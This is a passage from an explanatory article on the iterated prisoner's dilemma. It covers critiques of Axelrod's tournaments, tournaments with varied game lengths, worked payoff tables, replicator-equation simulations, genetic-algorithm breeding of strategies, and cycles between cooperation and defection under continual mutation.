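| Nydegger | 42% | 10% |
| Grofman | 31% | 10% |

Tit for tat (TFT) reached the final more often than any other program but seldom won it. The final usually left out the programs against which TFT had gained its lead. Nearly all the finalists were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, so they earned almost the same from one another.

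Very small differences therefore decided the finals. In one example, the finalists were TFT, Stein and Rapoport's program and Rudy Nydegger's. According to the published scores, Stein and Rapoport's program would have won with 1,796 points over three games, to the others' 1,795 each. Stein and Rapoport's program beat TFT by 600 to 595, which is the score when one player starts defecting in the second-to-last round. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat TFT by the same score.

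These results support the claim that format matters, but they depend a lot on everyone knowing that the game would last 200 rounds. A program could not gain points this way in the second tournament, where the players did not know how long a game would last. A two-stage version of that tournament might still have had a different winner, but Rapoport and colleagues did not test one.

Their second objection is to Axelrod's scoring, which added up points, whereas most sports count matches won. TFT can never win a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) confirmed this in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by matches won, TFT came last. Scott Feld's program won the most matches, twelve, although it had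 come eleventh on points.

In Axelrod's first tournament, a program's rank by matches won had almost no relationship to its rank by points earned. In the 2004 tournament, which had more than 220 programs and occasional mistakes, programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

Counting wins instead of points, however, changes the game. ALLD can never lose a match, since it earns at least as much as its opponent in every round. If players care only about finishing ahead of each other, mutual cooperation has no advantage over mutual defection, and there is no dilemma. Points are the right measure if the payoffs represent what players want, as they do in the calculation of the minimum discount factor. Critics can still fairly object that TFT's tournament wins don't show how to beat a particular rival.

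The third objection is that Axelrod used only one set of payoffs. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had tested people on seven versions of the game and found cooperation rates between 27% and 77%. The lowest rate came from payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, for which TFT's minimum discount factor is 0.96, compared with 2/3 for Axelrod's payoffs. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues suspect that TFT would not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, such as 200, 1, −1 and −200. They did not run such a tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

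The 2025 reproduction does little to settle these objections, because it uses Axelrod's format, scoring and payoffs throughout. It does show that TFT's victory in the second tournament was not a fluke of the random moves. It also supports Rapoport and colleagues' broader point that a strategy's rank depends on how its rivals do against everyone else. Borufsen's program can overtake TFT when a newcomer joins, even though the two programs still earn the same from each other.

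### What happens in short games?

Games in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 rounds, which gave players plenty of time to recover from an opening defection. Glynatsi and Knight varied the length of the game in a much larger set of tournaments, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For each of 11,420 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the Axelrod-Python library. Each group played four tournaments, with and without mistakes and with either a fixed number of rounds or a constant chance of ending after each round.

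Trained strategies did best when each game lasted a fixed number of rounds, between 1 and 200, and no strategy made mistakes. TFT typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. Unlike in Axelrod's tournaments, strategies did not play against copies of themselves, so TFT was not guaranteed a fully cooperative partner.

Defection did much better when games had a constant chance of ending. ALLD, which always defects, had the second-best typical rank of all 195 strategies, and the winners usually cooperated on less than 10% of their moves. But this result comes mostly from very short games. Glynatsi and Knight chose the chance of ending at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the tournaments had games that lasted fewer than two rounds on average.

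Glynatsi and Knight found that the leading defectors began to dominate once the chance of the game ending after each round reached about 0.1. This corresponds to a δ of 0.9, well above TFT's minimum of 2/3, and an average of ten rounds per game. In longer games, ALLD dropped out of the top fifteen, and the leading strategies included trained programs, grim trigger and a version of TFT that defects forever once its opponent defects twice in a row.

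With mistakes, long games favoured defection again. In 568 tournaments where the chance of ending was below 0.1 and the chance of error was below 0.5, ALLD had the best typical rank. Error rates this high often make it impossible to tell whether an opponent is responding at all, so reciprocating gains little.

Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice based on these tournaments. They still recommend being nice, but only when games are long or free of mistakes. They say a strategy should be quick to retaliate in short games and generous when moves can go wrong. They also disagree with Axelrod's warnings against envy and excessive cleverness, since the best strategies in their tournaments were often complex and took some advantage of weaker opponents. Finally, they recommend cooperating about as often as the other players do, which a strategy can do only if it has some way of finding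 out how cooperative those players are.

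## Why do tournaments and evolutionary dynamics give different answers?

A strategy can win a tournament but be unable to spread in an evolving population. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, ALLD wins a tournament against TFT and ALLC, but it cannot invade a population of TFT players.

Evolutionary simulations also differ in their results. When Axelrod let the shares of his tournament entries change, cooperative entries took over. In simulations that keep introducing new strategies, populations alternate between cooperation and defection, even when δ is far above the minimum.

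### A tournament worked by hand

The table gives the total that each strategy in the left column earns against each opponent at δ = 0.9.

| | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Tit for two tats | Suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 17.6 | 10 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 30 | 8.1 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| **Suspicious TFT** | 32 | 10 | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

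A strategy's tournament score is its average payoff against all opponents (its row in the payoff table), whereas its collective stability depends on what each strategy earns against it (its column). TFT is stable against the strategies in the table because none earns more than 30 against it, which is what TFT earns against itself. Tit for two tats is not stable because suspicious TFT earns 32 against it, more than the 30 that tit for two tats earns against itself.

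Suppose ALLC, ALLD and TFT enter a tournament in which each strategy also plays a copy of itself. Tit for two tats then joins, followed by suspicious TFT. The average scores are as follows, with the winner in bold.

| Field | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Tit for two tats | Suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three entries | 20.0 | **24.7** | 23.0 | | |
| Four entries | 22.5 | 22.9 | **24.8** | 24.5 | |
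| Five entries | 23.4 | 20.3 | 24.5 | **25.0** | 22.1 |

Adding a strategy to a tournament can change the winner, but it doesn't change TFT's minimum discount factor of 2/3, because the proof already covers every possible mutant. Tit for two tats won the largest tournament but is not stable at any discount factor.

A higher δ does not necessarily help TFT beat ALLD in a tournament. With three entries (TFT, ALLC and ALLD), ALLD beats TFT by exactly 5 points in total at every δ, all of them gained in the first round. In each later round, both earn 7 points: TFT gets 3 from ALLC, 3 from its copy and 1 from ALLD, while ALLD gets 5 from ALLC, 1 from TFT and 1 from its copy. With four entries, TFT overtakes ALLD once δ is above about 0.84, and with five, once δ is above about 0.74. Tournaments can therefore have their own δ thresholds, but these depend on which strategies enter.

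### The tournaments did not test the minimum

Axelrod's second tournament used a δ of 0.99654, far above TFT's minimum of 2/3. At that δ, a match lasts 289 rounds on average, compared with three at a δ of 2/3. In the tournament, each pair played five matches, the shortest of which lasted 63 rounds.

At the announced δ, a player who meets TFT can expect 867 points from cooperating throughout, 724 from alternating and 293 from always defecting. The entrants knew that TFT had won before, so they had good reason to write programs that cooperated with it. TFT's victory is consistent with the threshold but is no evidence of where it lies.

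Testing the threshold would require a population of TFT players with a few alternators added, at values of δ above and below 2/3. Rerunning the tournament with shorter games would not be enough, because its entries also earn points from many opponents other than TFT.

The threshold does not apply to the first tournament, because everyone knew that each game would last 200 rounds. Two TFT players earn 600 points each, but a mutant that plays TFT for 199 rounds and defects in the last earns 602 against TFT, so TFT is not a best reply to itself. Treating 200 rounds as an average length, which gives a δ of 0.995, would wrongly suggest that TFT was stable.

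### Axelrod's ecological simulation

After the second tournament, Axelrod simulated what might happen if people kept submitting the successful programs and gave up on the unsuccessful ones. All 63 programs started with equal shares. If a program had share x and average score f, and the population's average score was f̄, its share in the next generation was

x′ = x × f/f̄.

The change in its share is therefore

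x′ − x = x(f − f̄)/f̄.

The evolutionary simulation uses the discrete-time replicator equation, which multiplies each program's share of the population by its score divided by the average score. A program that scores 10% above average therefore grows its share by 10% in a generation. Because growth depends on the ratio of scores, adding 10 points to every payoff would slow the simulation but leave the minimum discount factors unchanged.

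Axelrod called the simulation "ecological" rather than evolutionary because it had no mutation. Programs could become more or less common, but no new ones could appear.

The eleven lowest-ranked programs lost half their share within five generations. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared and most of the middle third was shrinking. TFT led throughout all 1,000 generations.

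Paul Harrington's program was the only one in the tournament's top fifteen that ever defected first. It resembled TFT, but defected in round 37 and then more and more often unless the opponent retaliated at once. It finished eighth in 1980 and won about 2% of the reruns by Knight and colleagues. In the ecological simulation, its share grew for about 200 generations, then fell as the programs it exploited disappeared. By generation 1,000, Harrington's program had died out too.

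The small tournament with ALLC, ALLD and TFT shows the same pattern. ALLD won the tournament, but it dies out under the replicator equation when each strategy starts with a third of the population. Its share first rises to about 39%, then declines as ALLC becomes scarce. The final population is about 84% TFT and 16% ALLC.

The outcome also depends on the starting shares. If ALLD began with 90% of this population and the other two strategies with 5% each, ALLD would take over. Axelrod's simulation started from equal shares, so it did not show how many reciprocators the population needed for cooperation to win.

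### Did TFT take over completely?

In Axelrod's 1984 account, TFT was the most common program after 1,000 generations and was growing faster than any other, but its share was only about 14%. Several other programs that never defected first had survived alongside it. These results do not support Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 statement that TFT eventually displaced all the other programs and "went to fixation" (reached 100% of the population).

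Running the simulation longer would not have let TFT take over the whole population. TFT and the other nice programs all earn 3 points a round from one another, so TFT can gain on them only by scoring better against programs that defect first. Those programs disappear as TFT and similar programs spread.

Suppose TFT's share is growing 0.1% a generation faster than another nice program's, and this advantage shrinks by 1% each generation. TFT's share relative to the other program's will rise by only about another 10%, however long the simulation runs. ALLC survives in the three-strategy example for the same reason.

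Axelrod's simulation did not include random drift, which could eventually eliminate all but one of the nice programs. Cooperative programs replaced uncooperative ones in the simulation, and TFT became the most common, but it did not replace all the other cooperative programs.

### The first tournament's field

*Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), on the blog Un peu de math, describes an attempt to rebuild the tournament's fifteen programs from Axelrod's written descriptions, because their code is lost. Vincent Knight ran 500 repetitions of the rebuilt tournament, and TFT came eighth.

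The new winner was Bernard Grofman's program. It cooperates twice and then copies its opponent for five rounds. After that it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7.

The different ranking does not show that Axelrod miscounted, because the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals. For example, Axelrod's description of James Graaskamp's entry relies on another strategy without fully specifying it.

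Knight then used the average scores in the replicator equation, with equal starting shares. The top eight programs all survived, including TFT, and the cooperation rate approached 100%. TFT's drop from first place to eighth made little difference to the evolutionary result because the leading programs cooperated with one another.

Known game lengths could still undermine this result over a much longer period. Stein and Rapoport's program, one of the eight survivors, beats TFT 600 to 595 by defecting in the last two rounds. TFT also earns 600 against itself, but Stein and Rapoport's program earns 596 against its own copy, one point more than TFT earns against it. It should therefore gradually replace TFT if only those two programs remain. But an advantage of at most one point in 200 rounds was far too small to have a visible effect in Knight's run.

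### Breeding new strategies

The ecological simulations could select only among strategies that people had already written. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) searched for new ones with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on breeding.

Each strategy was a string of 70 Cs and Ds. Sixty-four of the letters specified a move after each possible outcome of the last three rounds. The other six supplied an imaginary history so that the strategy could make its first moves. There were 2⁷⁰ possible strings, or about 10²¹.

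Axelrod started with a population of 20 random strategies, which played 151-round games against eight programs from the second tournament. Scores against these eight programs explained 98% of the variation in the tournament's overall scores. More successful strategies had more offspring. The strings that encoded the offspring combined parts of two parents' strings and sometimes contained random changes. Axelrod ran this process for 50 generations and repeated the whole run 40 times.

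Most runs produced strategies that behaved much like TFT, and 95% of the time these strategies made the move TFT would have made. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unexpected defection, and then returned to cooperation.

In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better, scoring at least 450 points to TFT's 428. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to test how the opponent would respond. They then exploited one of the eight programs while establishing cooperation with most of the others. This reduced cooperation with two programs, but the strategies gained more from the one they exploited than they lost. When offspring had only one parent, just 5 of 40 runs produced strategies this successful.

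TFT had won the tournament, but it was not the best possible strategy against this field. Axelrod warned against calling the new strategies better than TFT in general, because they had evolved against opponents whose shares never changed. If those shares had depended on success, the program that the new strategies exploited would have become rarer, and their advantage would have shrunk.

Populations that had already evolved to resemble TFT had difficulty evolving the more profitable approach. A strategy that defects in the first round loses points unless it also makes good use of the opponent's response. A mutant would therefore need several changes at once, and each change alone might reduce its score. In this experiment, a strategy could withstand small changes without being the best available.

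Axelrod also did ten runs in which the evolving strategies played one another instead of the eight programs. At first, few strategies rewarded cooperation, so defectors did best and average scores fell. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that reciprocated began to spread, and cooperation and average scores recovered.

García and van Veelen cite this study as early evidence of cycles between cooperation and defection. But Axelrod describes one decline and one recovery, and the typical run he presents covers only 50 generations, which is too short to show whether cooperation would have lasted. García and van Veelen contrast such short runs with Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, which ran for as many as 90,000 generations and produced repeated cycles.

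### What happens when mutation never stops?

García and van Veelen's 2018 simulations started with ALLD and let mutation produce new strategies indefinitely. As in the simulations with assortment, each strategy was a machine with internal states, and mutation could eventually produce any such machine. A single mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next.

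In every generation, players met in random pairs and played one repeated game. Each member of the next generation then copied a player from the current one, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Biologists call this the *Wright–Fisher process*, which, unlike the Moran process, replaces the whole population at once.

The simulations used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.75 and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000. TFT easily meets the conditions for cooperation in this game:

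| Condition | Requirement | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| TFT is a best reply to itself | δ ≥ 1/3 | δ = 0.75 |
| TFT risk-dominates ALLD | δ > 1/2 | δ = 0.75 |
| Weak selection favours a lone TFT player replacing ALLD in a large population | δ > 0.6 | δ = 0.75 |

TFT would also spread against ALLD from any starting share above 1/6. Yet populations of 512 and 1,024 players both moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. The cycles were smoother in the larger population, where random differences in payoffs had less influence.

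García and van Veelen then checked whether the strategies that became common were best replies to themselves. They could not test a machine against every possible mutant, because there are infinitely many, so they calculated how much an opponent could earn from each of the machine's internal states.

TFT shows how this works. Let A be the most an opponent can expect when TFT is about to cooperate, and B the most when TFT is about to defect. If the opponent cooperates, TFT will cooperate next, and if the opponent defects, TFT will defect next. With the payoffs and δ used in the simulations,

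A = max{3 + 0.75A, 4 + 0.75B}

B = max{0 + 0.75A, 1 + 0.75B}.

The solution is A = 12 and B = 9. TFT also earns 12 against itself, so no mutant can do better. For a larger machine, the algorithm sets every state's value to zero, then recalculates all the values repeatedly. Each recalculation reduces the largest error to at most δ times its previous size, so the values converge.

García and van Veelen found that large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. The test for equilibrium works only for populations dominated by a single strategy, so it could miss equilibria of several strategies. The static analysis therefore describes well where populations stay between changes, but a strategy that passes the test may still be replaced later.

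To identify these changes, García and van Veelen treated a population as being at a single strategy when that strategy's share was at least 90%, so that short-lived mutants would not each count as a change. In 2016, they found that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures from equilibrium in populations of more than 500 players, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

In this game, for example, ALLD can enter a TFT population once more than about 56% of it has drifted to ALLC.

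García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, because their theorem covers every deterministic strategy. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how players explore new strategies.

The theorem does not cover games in which players make mistakes, and mistakes can make some cooperative strategies evolutionarily stable. Even without mistakes, the share of time a population spends cooperating depends on how long each phase of the cycle lasts.

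### Choosing which strategies can compete

Entrants choose which strategies compete in a tournament, whereas the researcher usually decides which strategies can appear in an evolutionary model. García and Traulsen argue that this decision can bias the result before selection has any effect.

If payoffs had no influence and mutations were rare and equally likely, a population choosing from the common list of ALLC, ALLD and TFT would spend a third of its time at each strategy. It would cooperate two-thirds of the time simply because ALLC and TFT cooperate with themselves.

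If we include all eight strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, each has a mirror image in the set, obtained by swapping cooperation and defection everywhere in its rule. ALLC and ALLD are mirror images, as are TFT and suspicious TFT. Whenever a strategy cooperates with a copy of itself, its mirror image defects against a copy of itself. Without selection, the eight strategies therefore average exactly 50% cooperation, whatever the value of δ.

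The shorter list includes TFT but not suspicious TFT. This omission raises the starting level of cooperation, but it also removes a strategy that helps populations move away from universal defection. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a simulation is needed to find the combined effect.

In García and Traulsen's simulations, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, including strategies outside the short list lowered cooperation only modestly. TFT and ALLD were still the most common strategies when selection was very strong. A model limited to the short list can therefore identify the main competitors but give the wrong overall level of cooperation.

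García and Traulsen do not object to simple models, but they recommend starting with every strategy that requires the same computing ability, then concentrating on the ones that prove important. They also want models to specify how players interact and to use assumptions based on observed behaviour. They raise a similar problem with models of costly punishment, where a researcher who lets players punish defectors must also decide whether they can punish cooperators.

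Listing every strategy becomes impractical as memory gets longer. Axelrod's three-round memory already allowed about 10²¹ strings. García and van Veelen avoided a fixed list by letting machines grow through mutation, but they had to choose how often each kind of mutation occurred. Some strategies are one mutation away from ALLD while others are many, so strategies don't all have an equal chance of appearing, even when the set is unlimited.

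### Where the approaches agree and differ

| | Stability test | Tournament | Ecological simulation | Simulation with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | One established strategy and rare mutants | A fixed field | The same field, with changing shares | Whatever strategies mutation has produced |
| **Can reciprocity succeed in long games?** | Yes | Yes, against suitable opponents | Yes, from suitable starting shares | Yes, but it may not last |
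| **What happens to cooperators who do not retaliate?** | Defectors can invade | They lose points to exploitative entries | They can survive if defectors disappear | They can become common enough for defectors to return |
| **How does ALLD do?** | It is stable at every δ | Its rank depends on the field | It may take over or die out | It can be replaced and later return |
| **How does TFT do with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0?** | It is collectively stable at δ ≥ 2/3 | It won both of Axelrod's tournaments | It led Axelrod's simulation without taking over | It can be replaced even when δ is above 2/3 |
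| **What can change the result?** | The payoffs, δ and the definition of stability | The entrants, game length and scoring | The entrants and their starting shares | Population size, selection and the pattern of mutation |
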